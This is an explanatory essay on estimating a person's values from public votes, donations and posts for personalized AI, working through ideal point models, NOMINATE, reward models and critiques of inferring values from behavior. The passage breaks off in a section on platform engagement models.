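# Estimating a person's value profile from public behavior for personalized AI

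## How a profile is inferred from choices

A value profile describes, in numbers or words, how much a person cares about each of several things relative to the others. An AI assistant could use such a profile to fit its advice to the person asking. Suppose a county commissioner, in a first conversation with an assistant, asks whether to sell inherited farmland to a developer. The assistant has only the commissioner's public record: some two hundred votes, a dozen donations and a few years of posts. The right answer depends on how much the commissioner cares about the family's history on the land, the wetland at its edge, and the money. Whether a public record can supply those weights is an old problem in political science, called ideal point estimation, which involves working out where legislators stand from how they vote.

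The record consists of behavior, such as a vote against a rezoning. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as the commissioner's preference that the parcel stay farmland rather than become a warehouse. Values are more general. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) define them as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. This generality makes values attractive for personalization. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) argue that preferences gathered in one kind of interaction show how a user behaves there, while values can carry over to new situations. The farmland question is new in this sense because no vote in the record was about selling the family's own land.

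Because values are so general, they are hard to infer from behavior. A vote against rezoning a wetland may come from concern for the wetland, worry about traffic, or a promise to a colleague. Two commissioners who care equally about nature may vote differently on a solar farm because they disagree about how it would affect birds. Inferring values therefore takes two steps, first from behavior to preferences and then from preferences to values. Political scientists have worked out the first step in the most detail.

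### The spatial model

The geometry comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, dates its beginnings to Coombs's year at Harvard in 1948–49. Coombs placed people and options in one common space. Each person has an ideal point, the position they like best, and prefers whichever option lies nearer to it. Ideal points can lie anywhere in the space, but some rankings are still impossible. If candidates A, B and C stand in that order on a left–right line, a voter may rank them ABC, BAC, BCA or CBA. No voter can put B last, because no point on the line is closer to both A and C than to B. Coombs saw that, given enough people's rankings, an analyst can use this constraint to recover the order of the candidates without knowing it beforehand, along with some information about the distances between them. He called the procedure unfolding.

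Under Coombs's rule, a voter who is even slightly nearer to the yes option always votes yes, but real voters are less consistent. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) presents a version of the rule that allows for chance, designed for roll-call votes, where each member's choice is recorded by name. The notation here follows *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025).

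Put the commissioner at a position θ on a line that runs from favoring development (negative numbers) to favoring land protection (positive numbers). A measure comes to a vote. A yes leads to rules at position ζ, and a no leads to rules at position ψ. The commissioner's liking for each outcome falls with the square of its distance from θ. A random term, η or ν, stands for everything else that might sway the vote:

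U(yes) = −(θ − ζ)² + η

U(no) = −(θ − ψ)² + ν

The commissioner votes yes if U(yes) is larger than U(no). When one subtracts the second line from the first and multiplies out the squares, the θ² terms cancel, which leaves an expression that is linear in θ:

U(yes) − U(no) = (ψ² − ζ²) + 2(ζ − ψ)θ + (η − ν)

The model assumes that η − ν follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Dividing through by σ then gives the probability of a yes:

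P(yes) = Φ(α + βθ), where α = (ψ² − ζ²)/σ and β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Statisticians call this form a probit model. (Clinton and colleagues give α the opposite sign, which changes nothing of substance.)

For example, suppose the yes option is at ζ = 1, the no option is at ψ = −1, and σ = 4. Then α = (1 − 1)/4 = 0 and β = 2 × 2/4 = 1. A commissioner at θ = 0.5 votes yes with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69. A commissioner at θ = −1, whose ideal is the no option, still votes yes with probability Φ(−1), or 0.16, because σ is large. With σ = 1, the commissioner at 0.5 would vote yes with probability 0.98.

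The coefficients α and β together fix the midpoint between the two options, where a person is equally likely to choose either. The size of β shows how sharply the vote separates people on either side of that midpoint. Clinton and colleagues point out that educational testers use the same equation under the name item response theory. In testing, the hidden quantity is a pupil's ability, α reflects how hard a question is, and β reflects how well the question separates strong pupils from weak ones.

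### From many votes to one position

Estimation reverses the calculation so far, inferring the commissioner's position from votes instead of predicting a vote from a known position. For example, the commissioner might vote yes, yes and no on three measures with midpoints at −1, 0 and 1, respectively, each with β = 1. For any candidate value of θ, the probability of that record under the model is the product of the probabilities of the three votes.

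| Candidate θ | Yes on measure 1 | Yes on measure 2 | No on measure 3 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The estimate of θ is about 0.6, the value at which the record is most probable. This estimate is imprecise, because a commissioner at 0 would cast the same three votes only a little less often. Narrowing the range takes many more votes, and the most informative are those on which the person sometimes votes yes and sometimes no. A commissioner who voted yes on everything could be anywhere far enough to the right.

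The table treats the midpoints and the β values as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them too, from everyone's votes at once. For the 105th U.S. Senate, with 100 members and 534 roll calls that were not unanimous, a one-dimensional model has 1,168 unknowns, one position for each senator and two coefficients for each vote. If the analyst knew the underlying utilities, ordinary regression would yield the positions from the coefficients, or the coefficients from the positions. In the method Clinton and colleagues describe, a computer therefore starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly fills in each set of unknowns from the current guesses at the others. It keeps drawing new values, so it ends with a range of plausible positions for each legislator as well as a best guess. The faster method that Seo and colleagues build on alternates in a similar way but stops at the single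 most probable set of values. NOMINATE, an older and widely used family of estimates for Congress, uses the same geometry with a different utility curve and error term.

The updating rule of Seo and colleagues sets a person's new position by weighing a starting assumption about where people usually stand against the evidence from each vote. Votes with a large β count for more than votes with a β near zero, which have almost no effect. For example, 66 of the 1,073 roll calls that Clinton and colleagues analyzed from the 106th U.S. House did not separate members along the main dimension. When someone has a short record, the starting assumption outweighs the votes, so the estimate stays close to the average.

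The county commissioner's profile is harder to estimate this way because a five-member board yields only five votes on each measure, which is little evidence of what the measure was about, whereas the House yields more than four hundred. Donations fit the same scheme if the analyst treats giving and not giving as the two options. Posts fit less easily, because someone must first decide which options the person was choosing between. The basic model also assumes sincere choices, meaning that people pick the option they prefer, and it treats the random terms as independent across votes and people, but vote trading violates both assumptions.

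### From a position to a set of values

The assistant could infer from an estimate of 0.6 that the commissioner leans toward protecting land, but not why. For advice on selling a family farm, the reason may matter more than the leaning. Psychologists who study values usually start by asking people directly.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed the best-known scheme, a list of ten basic values, in 1992, and he and his colleagues refined it into 19 in 2012. The list includes tradition, achievement, personal security, concern for nature, and power through control of resources. The values are arranged in a circle. A person can pursue neighboring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, in one action, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict. A profile is therefore a set of priorities. If someone rates all 19 values as very important, the ratings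 show little about which value they would put first when two conflict.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) describe and test in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, measures these values with 57 items, three per value. Each item describes what matters to another person, without mentioning values, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reproduces the item "It is important to her to care for nature." The score for each value is the average of its three items.

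People differ in how freely they agree with such statements, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh subtract each respondent's average score from their score for each value. Someone who rates nature at 5 but averages 5.2 across all the values gets −0.2 for nature. Someone who rates it at 4 and averages 3.4 gets +0.6, which indicates a higher priority despite the lower rating.

They also show how an assistant might use the result. For each question, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the user's score for that value and keeps the two values with the highest products. Suppose the commissioner scored +0.9 on tradition, +0.6 on nature and −0.8 on control of resources, and all three were fully relevant to the farmland. The instructions to the assistant would then name tradition and nature as priorities and mark control of resources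 as something this user ranks low.

Even a direct questionnaire measures values imperfectly. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested one on 53,472 respondents and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. The commissioner has not filled one in, so an assistant with only the public record would have to guess the answers.

A profile can also be written in prose. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's ratings, on matters such as political opinions or offensive speech, and had it write a short description of the values that would explain them. A separate model then used the description to predict the same person's other ratings. The person can read and correct such a description, unlike a score on a latent dimension (an unobserved scale inferred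 from patterns across many choices).

### The reward model

AI developers have their own way of learning from choices, and it resembles the spatial model closely. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are expected to prefer them. They then adjust the assistant toward responses that score well. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, give the standard formula, which goes by the names of Bradley and Terry, sometimes with Luce added. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

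P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training finds the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable, just as the table above identifies the most probable θ. The spatial model uses a normal curve to convert a difference in squared distances into a probability, while Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve to convert a difference in scores. Chen and colleagues build reward models from ideal points.

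The standard formula has no θ, so it gives each response one score for everybody. A model fitted this way to everyone's preferences together is called a pooled model. Suppose 70 of 100 users always prefer a cautious answer on selling land and the other 30 always prefer a bold one. The pooled model has a gap of about 0.85 between the two answers' scores and predicts that every user will prefer the cautious answer with probability 0.70. This matches the group's overall rate but no individual user's, which is either 1 or 0. A personalized reward model adds parameters or text specific to one user, and a value profile would enter the model this way.

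### Held-out choices and self-consistency

A profile with enough parameters can reproduce any record it was fitted to, so a good fit is weak evidence that the profile is accurate. Researchers usually address this by estimating the profile from some of a person's choices and testing how well it predicts the rest. Sorensen and colleagues test their written profiles this way.

The score on such a test should be judged against how consistently people repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 U.S. adults answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and then answer them again two weeks later. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, a figure known as the self-consistency ceiling. A language model given only a person's demographics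 matched 60.4% of the answers, barely more than the 59.3% matched by predicting the most common answer for everyone. Given a two-hour interview and the person's other survey responses, the model matched 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way from the most-common-answer baseline to the ceiling.

A very good profile could in principle predict a person's answers somewhat more accurately than the person repeats them, so the repeat rate is not a strict ceiling on accuracy. If someone gives their favored answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, their answers in two separate sittings will agree 82% of the time, but a profile that always predicts the favored answer will be right 90% of the time. Repeat answers are still useful for estimating how much of a person's behavior is noise.

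Researchers disagree about how well these methods can infer a profile for someone like the commissioner. One view, which grew out of the study of legislatures, holds that a few latent dimensions capture most of what can be predicted, so a moderate number of votes is enough. Critics reply that no amount of behavior alone reveals values, because the same acts fit many combinations of aims, beliefs and pressures. A newer view is that language models might infer a richer profile from what people write than anyone could compute from votes. The dispute covers four questions: whether even unlimited data would single out one profile (identification), how many separate scales it takes to describe a person (dimensionality), what happens when people vote, give and post for effect (strategic behavior), and how well each kind of profile predicts held-out choices.

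## The view that a few dimensions capture most of it

The belief that a few latent dimensions can describe a person's politics rests mostly on evidence from the U.S. Congress. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, argue that "a very simple dynamic voting model" accounts for most congressional votes, even though members answer to party leaders, committees, lobbyists and voters. They fitted the model to nearly every recorded vote from 1789 to 1985, covering 9,759 House members, 1,714 senators, 70,234 roll calls and more than ten million individual choices. A single dimension, running roughly from liberal to conservative, correctly classified about four in five of those choices. If the same held for the county commissioner, one number would capture most of what anyone could predict from two hundred votes.

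### How NOMINATE works

Poole and Rosenthal called their method NOMINATE, for nominal three-step estimation. It shares the geometry of the spatial model described earlier and differs in how liking falls with distance. For an outcome at distance d from the member's ideal point,

U = u + ε, where u = s × exp(−d²/8)

The number s, which is the same for everyone, sets how strongly distance governs the vote compared with the random term ε. (Poole and Rosenthal write β for s, but β already stands for how sharply a vote separates people.) They chose a random term that leads to a logistic curve:

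P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(no) − u(yes)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with closeness to the ideal point replacing a response's score. In the earlier example, the commissioner is at 0.5, the yes option at 1 and the no option at −1. With s = 15.75, a typical value for Congress, u(yes) is 15.27 and u(no) is 11.89, so the commissioner votes yes with probability 0.97.

The utility curve is bell-shaped, so it levels off far from the ideal point. Poole and Rosenthal wanted to allow for a very liberal senator who sees little difference between a conservative proposal and an extremely conservative one. Close to the ideal point, though, the bell nearly matches a quadratic curve. At a distance of 1, exp(−d²/8) and the matching quadratic, 1 − d²/8, both equal about 0.88. At a distance of 4, they are 0.14 and −1. Most of the distances estimated for Congress fell in the range before the bell begins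 to level off.

To estimate the positions, the computer first needs a rough map. It takes the percentage of votes on which two members agreed, subtracts it from 100 and divides by 50. Two members who agreed on 75% of their shared votes are therefore 0.5 apart, and two who never agreed are 2 apart. A scaling routine finds positions that roughly reproduce these distances, and the computer then improves them in three steps:

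1. It holds the members still and finds the yes and no positions that make the recorded votes on each roll call most probable.
2. It holds the roll calls still and finds the most probable position for each member.
3. It holds both still and re-estimates s.

The cycle repeats until the positions correlate above 0.99 with those from the previous round. With the roll calls held fixed, each member's best position depends only on that member's own votes, so the computer can solve thousands of small problems instead of one with about 300,000 unknowns. The 1990 version also lets members' positions move steadily left or right over their careers.

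### How it compares with the Bayesian model

Clinton and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which updates a starting assumption with evidence from the votes, whereas NOMINATE finds only the single set of values that fits best. NOMINATE's traditional error margins are calculated as if the roll calls' positions were known, although these are also estimates. Lewis and Poole concede that the margins probably understate the true uncertainty, and later versions of NOMINATE calculate them by simulation instead.

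For a large legislature, the two methods give nearly the same positions. Clinton and colleagues applied both to the 106th House (1999–2000), and the results correlated at 0.996. They differed mainly at the extremes. NOMINATE drops very lopsided votes, so it used 871 roll calls while the Bayesian model used 1,073, and the extra votes helped to separate the most liberal Democrats from one another. NOMINATE also gave no position for Bob Livingston, who resigned after voting on only 19 roll calls, while the Bayesian model could still estimate one.

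Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, attribute the close agreement to the utility curves being nearly identical around the ideal point. They concede that the starting assumption inevitably matters more when there are few members or few votes, as on a county board.

### How much of the voting one line explains

A model classifies a vote correctly when it gives the member's actual choice the higher probability. For the version in which members may drift over time, Poole and Rosenthal report these percentages for 1789–1985:

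| Votes | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| House, all scaled votes | 83.0 | 85.2 |
| House, minority of at least 40% | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Senate, all scaled votes | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| Senate, minority of at least 40% | 79.4 | 83.6 |

These figures measure how well the estimates fit the same votes used to produce them, and predicting that everyone sides with the majority would already be right about two-thirds of the time. Still, adding a third dimension in the Senate improved the fit by only one percentage point, while requiring 77,479 more parameters. Poole and Rosenthal conclude that even the second dimension is less important than the first.

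How well a single dimension fits congressional votes has varied widely over time. One dimension correctly classified 70.2% of votes in the House of 1851–52, when the conflict over slavery was breaking up the party system, and 84.1% in the House of 1981–82. Clinton and colleagues, using their own one-dimensional model, reported 89.9% for the 106th House.

A skeptic could object that one dimension might do well even if members cared equally about two, because most votes would line up partly with any line drawn through the space. Poole and Rosenthal worked out how well it would do. Suppose that ideal points are spread evenly over a disc and that everyone votes without error. A single line would then classify 78.9% of votes correctly, which is close to the real figure. Real votes contain errors, however, and a two-dimensional model with fixed positions gets only 83.5% of them right. The line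 would catch 78.9% of those votes, and it would be right by accident on 21.1% of the remaining 16.5%:

0.835 × 78.9% + 0.165 × 21.1% = 69.4%

The actual one-dimensional figure is at least ten points higher, which is good evidence against two equally important dimensions. A second dimension could still matter a lot on particular votes, and researchers disagree about how many dimensions are needed.

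Poole and Rosenthal also showed how the map could have forecast a vote outside their data, the Senate's rejection of Robert Bork for the Supreme Court in 1987. Using senators' positions from 1985, they reasoned that once Arlen Specter, a moderate Republican, had announced his opposition, everyone to his left would also vote no. Likewise, Charles Grassley's support implied that everyone to his right would vote yes. They evenly split the four senators in between and assigned newcomers by party, which gave a forecast of 59–41 against Bork. The actual vote was 58–42, and the model was right about 93 of the 100 senators.

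The forecast depended on the early announcements, because they showed where the nomination fell on the line. Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge that their model cannot explain why the Senate rejected Bork but unanimously confirmed Antonin Scalia, who was perhaps just as conservative. An assistant would have the same difficulty with the inherited farmland. Even if it knew the commissioner's exact position, it could not predict the choice until someone decided where "sell" and "keep" lie on the same line.

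### Positions that last

A profile estimated from old votes is useful only if the person has not changed much since. To check how much members of Congress change, Poole and Rosenthal estimated a separate one-dimensional map for each two-year Congress and compared the positions of members who served in more than one.

| Period | House, next Congress | House, four Congresses later | Senate, next Congress | Senate, four Congresses later |
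|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–1860 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1945–1978 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Correlations this high could hide a drift shared by all the longer-serving members, so Poole and Rosenthal also estimated each member's movement relative to colleagues whose careers overlapped. They found almost no such movement after the Second World War. They concluded that Congress changed far more because new members replaced old ones than because sitting members changed their positions. They suggest that members' positions are stable partly because risk-averse voters value a predictable politician and a settled reputation helps with raising money. Poole (1981) had already found similar stability in interest groups' ratings of senators.

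Individual positions can still shift abruptly. Clinton and colleagues compared senators before and after James Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Jeffords moved to the left. Tom Daschle, who became majority leader, moved much further in rank, from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st. Trent Lott, who lost that post, moved from about 77th to 97th. Their convictions are unlikely to have changed so much in a few weeks, so an estimated position can reflect someone's role or tactics. Tactical votes also help explain why roll-call methods can misplace the "Squad," a group of left-wing House Democrats.

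### Why one position predicts many

One number can predict many votes in Congress, on issues as different as missiles and the minimum wage. Poole and Rosenthal's explanation is that politicians' views on separate issues come in bundles, which the political scientist Philip Converse had called "constraint" in 1964. A liberal in the 1980s who wanted a higher minimum wage probably also opposed the MX missile and aid to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and supported federal funding for health care. These issues have little to do with one another, yet knowing a politician's view on wages was enough to predict the others "with a fair degree of reliability."

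Positions on missiles and wages can be bundled even if members don't think about the two issues in the same terms. Members of a coalition may trade support, each voting for the others' causes, which would produce the same pattern. The cause of the bundling hardly matters for prediction, but it matters more for learning what a member actually values.

If bundling is real, votes on different subjects should produce similar maps. Poole and Rosenthal tested this with the 1,540 roll calls of the 95th House (1977–78). They divided the votes into four groups (government management, social welfare, foreign and defense policy, and a mixed remainder), estimated a one-dimensional map from each, and compared the distances between pairs of members across the maps. The foreign and defense map differed somewhat from the others, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The maps from the other three groups correlated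 with each other at 0.88 to 0.91.

Some issues have not fit the main dimension. From the early 1940s to the early 1970s, civil rights divided Southern Democrats from Northern ones and required a second dimension. Farm policy gradually stopped fitting the map at all, and Poole and Rosenthal suspect the same of any issue that moves money between particular places. This is a bad sign for the commissioner's case, because much of a county board's work concerns who gains and loses from a decision about a particular piece of land. The evidence from Congress gives little reason to expect such votes to line up with the rest of someone's politics.

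### From votes to donations, follows and likes

If one ideological position underlies a person's views on many issues, it should also show in political acts other than votes, such as campaign donations. In *Ideology and Interests in the Political Marketplace*, Bonica (2013) estimated positions from contributions by political action committees, which raise money for candidates, while allowing for nonideological reasons to give. The estimates used no voting records, but for sitting members of Congress they correlated strongly with positions based on votes.

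In *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace*, Bonica (2014) extended the approach to more than 100 million state and federal contribution records, placing members of Congress, governors, state legislators, interest groups and individual donors on one scale. Donors who give to both a state legislator and a U.S. senator make it possible to compare the two politicians, even though they never vote on the same bill. The same method could place a county commissioner on a scale with national politicians, although a dozen donations would give only a rough estimate.

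On social media, the choice is whether to follow or endorse a politician. Barberá, in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, models the probability that a Twitter user at position θ follows a political account at position φ:

P(follow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b − γ(θ − φ)²)))

Here a is the account's popularity, b is the user's interest in politics, and γ sets how much distance matters. Without a and b, the model would place famous accounts too close to their followers, since many people follow Barack Obama whatever their politics.

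Robert Bond and Solomon Messing used a simpler calculation for Facebook, where users can publicly "like" a politician's page. For each pair of pages, they computed the share of one page's fans who also liked the other. They extracted the main dimension from these shares and gave each user the average position of the pages the user had liked.

All three kinds of estimate can be checked against DW-NOMINATE, a later version of Poole and Rosenthal's method that has become the usual benchmark.

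| Public act | Data | Members of Congress compared | Correlation with DW-NOMINATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | More than 100 million contribution records | Incumbents | 0.89 |
| Twitter follows | 301,537 U.S. users and 318 political accounts | 231 members | 0.94 (House), 0.95 (Senate) |
| Facebook likes | 6.2 million U.S. users and 1,223 pages | 465 pages | 0.94 |

The correlations are impressively high for acts as different as writing a check and clicking a button, but much of their strength comes from the gap between the parties, and agreement within each party is considerably weaker. The method also works less well in some other countries. When Barberá applied it to Britain, it placed the Liberal Democrats at almost the same position as the Conservatives, their coalition partners at the time. Barberá suspects that a single scale merges the two main dimensions that politics usually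 has in much of Europe.

Evidence about people who don't hold office is thinner. Barberá matched 2,707 Twitter users to their donation records, and the positions estimated from the two sources correlated at 0.80. Bond and Messing surveyed 20,027 Facebook users and found that average scores rose steadily from self-described liberals to moderates to conservatives. But the scores barely separated "liberal" from "very liberal," which is unsurprising given that the average user in their data had liked only about three political pages.

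Even these people are unusually political. Barberá began with nearly 33 million followers of U.S. political accounts and removed those who were inactive, automated or abroad. Users also had to follow at least three political accounts and to have mentioned Obama or Mitt Romney in at least three tweets before the 2012 election. Fewer than 1% of the original followers remained. Barberá calls the sample highly self-selected but argues that this does no harm when estimating politicians' positions, because politically interested users know whom they are following. The limitation is more serious when profiling the users themselves. The commissioner, who votes in public, donates and posts, resembles the people in these studies, but most people who consult an AI assistant leave a much smaller political record.

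## The view that behavior alone does not reveal values

Critics of the few-dimensions view accept that a position estimated from votes can predict other votes, but they dispute that it reveals the person's values. A position summarizes how someone acted in one setting, among particular colleagues, on whatever came up for a vote. To infer from it what the person cares about, an analyst has to assume something about why they acted that way, and the acts alone cannot confirm the assumption. A longer public record would therefore not necessarily solve the problem.

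Commissioners could have a position of 0.6 because they love wetlands, because they defer to voters who do, or because they believe state law forbids most rezonings. Commissioners with these different motives might all vote the same way on the next rezoning, so a test on held-out votes would not distinguish them.

### What a judge's score measures

Judges are a good test of this view because their job is to apply the law whether or not they like the result. The political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn estimate positions for U.S. Supreme Court justices from their votes, using an item response model in which positions can shift over time. On their website, Martin-Quinn Scores, they describe the results as measures of "judicial ideology." Quinn has warned against reading too much into such scores, though Ho and Quinn (2010), in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, defend them as summaries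 of how justices' votes differ, even for readers who doubt the spatial theory behind them. But a scale that matches the familiar left–right picture of the Court may reflect views about law as much as policy.

Ho and Morse (2017), in *New Measurement Technologies*, explain why the spatial theory fits courts less well than legislatures. The theory assumes that voters choose sincerely between the status quo and a proposal, both located on a line of policies. A judge, however, may uphold a statute because the constitution allows it, even while thinking it is bad policy. In that case θ, the estimated position, "could just as well capture jurisprudential differences," such as how far judges think courts should defer to elected officials.

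Proponents of this view cite Justice Robert Jackson as an example. In 1943, he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. In 1949, he dissented when the Court struck down a Chicago ordinance against inflammatory speech. Between the two cases, he spent a year as chief U.S. counsel at the Nuremberg trial. Many scholars believe that Nuremberg made him more conservative. Others argue that he weighed speech against public order the same way in both opinions, and that only the facts differed.

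Ho and Morse estimated Jackson's position separately for his votes before and after the trial and found that he had clearly moved from near the middle of the Court to its right edge. But the estimates do not show whether he had come to value order more, or valued it as much as before and now believed it was easier to lose.

A clear pattern in the votes need not be political. In *Partisan Voting on the California Supreme Court*, Gergen, Carrillo and colleagues (2020) fitted the same kind of model to the court's non-unanimous decisions from 1910 to 2011. After 1959, the main dimension closely matched the justices' political reputations. In the first half of the century it usually did not, although the justices divided along political lines in some cases, such as disputes between labor and capital. They split in other ways in criminal and private-law cases, which made up most of the docket.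 The change came gradually between 1939 and 1959, when the court's membership was stable, so new appointments cannot explain it.

The equation was the same throughout, so Gergen and colleagues could tell a political dimension from a nonpolitical one only because they had outside information about the justices. *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) distinguishes measures based on a judge's votes from measures based on information that predates those votes. The Segal–Cover score is of the second kind and comes from newspaper editorials about each Supreme Court nominee. Ho and Morse note that it predicts votes on civil rights and liberties fairly well but does worse in other areas of law, so outside information has gaps too.

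### How the agenda changes a scale

In Congress, the main dimension usually looks political, but its content can change with the issues of the day. *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology* (Caughey and Schickler, 2016) examines the 1920s, when party lines did not match the main ideological divisions. John Nance Garner, a leading House Democrat and future Speaker, was well to the right of progressive Democrats on taxes, but DW-NOMINATE places him at the far left of the party, to the left of well-known liberals such as Adolph Sabath of Chicago.

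As an alternative to NOMINATE, Caughey and Schickler estimated senators' positions from 75 roll calls that the Conference for Progressive Political Action had used to judge them. The two NOMINATE dimensions together explained 69% of the variation in the new scores among Republicans but only 36% among Democrats. Democrats' NOMINATE scores were therefore a poor guide to how progressive they were.

The disagreement is partly about what "ideology" means. For Poole and Rosenthal, it is a set of positions that tend to go together. For Caughey and Schickler, it is a fairly coherent set of general ideas from which a person's specific positions follow. An assistant advising on the farm needs to know the commissioner's ideology in the second, stricter sense, because it has to work out the commissioner's view on a question that never came to a vote.

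The R Street Institute, a think tank, goes further and argues that NOMINATE scores reflect what comes up for a vote much more than what legislators think. That is probably too strong for the modern Congress, where members keep similar positions for decades and votes on most subjects place them similarly. The concern is more serious for a county board. If the board spends four years on warehouses and the next four on solar farms, the commissioner's "land protection" score may come to mean something different even if it stays at 0.6.

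### Why simplicity does not pick out the right values

One might hope that with enough observations, in enough settings, only one account of a person's values would survive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this hope fails even for an observer who knows everything a person would ever do. They work with three objects:

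- The policy π lists what the person does in every possible situation.
- The reward function R gives a number from −1 to 1 for how good each action is, by the person's own lights, in each situation.
- The decision procedure D turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes.

A pair (D, R) explains the person's behavior if D(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants R.

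The first result is that any reward function R is compatible with a person's policy π, because one can always choose a decision procedure that ignores R and outputs π. This policy already specifies what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists generally do, gives little reason to reject some absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the behavior can also generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because a program can build each of them from π in a few extra steps.

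| Decision procedure | Reward function | What it implies about the commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Do π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Cares about nothing |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always errs |

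A preference for simplicity favors absurd explanations over sensible ones, because a sensible explanation has to be longer to specify how, and how much, the person departs from rationality. For example, psychologists have found that people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include many such details and settle disputed questions, such as which choices count as mistakes.

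Simplicity does not even settle whether a person likes or dislikes something. Take a sensible pair (D, R), and define a reversed procedure −D, which does with any reward function what D would do with its negative. Then

(−D)(−R) = D(R) = π

One explanation for why a commissioner protects wetlands is that the commissioner loves them and is competent at protecting them. Another, almost exactly as simple, is that the commissioner hates wetlands and reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy that hatred.

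These results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, supported by argument but not proven, and the result about reversed values doesn't depend on it.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree about one another's aims, so they must be relying on something besides behavior and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call this additional information normative assumptions, including beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

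They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. These aims are opposites in this hand, but either would explain the call. One could learn more by watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards, but interpreting those hands also requires assumptions about how she thinks.

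The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so anyone who trains a standard reward model on human choices makes this assumption.

Defenders of inference from behavior can reply that such ordinary assumptions are often good enough. No one seriously believes that the commissioner hates everything they vote for. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an analyst needs assumptions, but it does not show that the usual ones give bad answers. They concede that treating choices as preferences is often an acceptable approximation, and they hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

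The reply is strongest when people's mistakes are random, because random mistakes average out over many choices, while the effects of consistent pressures do not. Suppose the commissioner votes for 80% of the measures that the board's chair sponsors. Under Bradley–Terry, this implies that the appeal of voting yes exceeds that of voting no by 1.39. But if a wish to please the chair adds 2 to the appeal of every yes vote, the commissioner's own preference is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and without that wish the commissioner would vote yes only 35% of the time. A thousand more votes under the same chair would make the 1.39 more precise but would not show how much of it comes from the wish to please the chair. Public acts are especially open to such pressures.

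### When people act against their own wishes

A person's own impulses can also make behavior a misleading guide to values. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

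They model a user as two selves. The considered self decides whether to visit a platform and enjoys its content for a while. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gains nothing more, but the session continues as long as each item hooks the impulsive self, which happens with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If an item is worth v on average while interest lasts, and the time spent on it is worth W elsewhere, then for anyone who visits,

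Average items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

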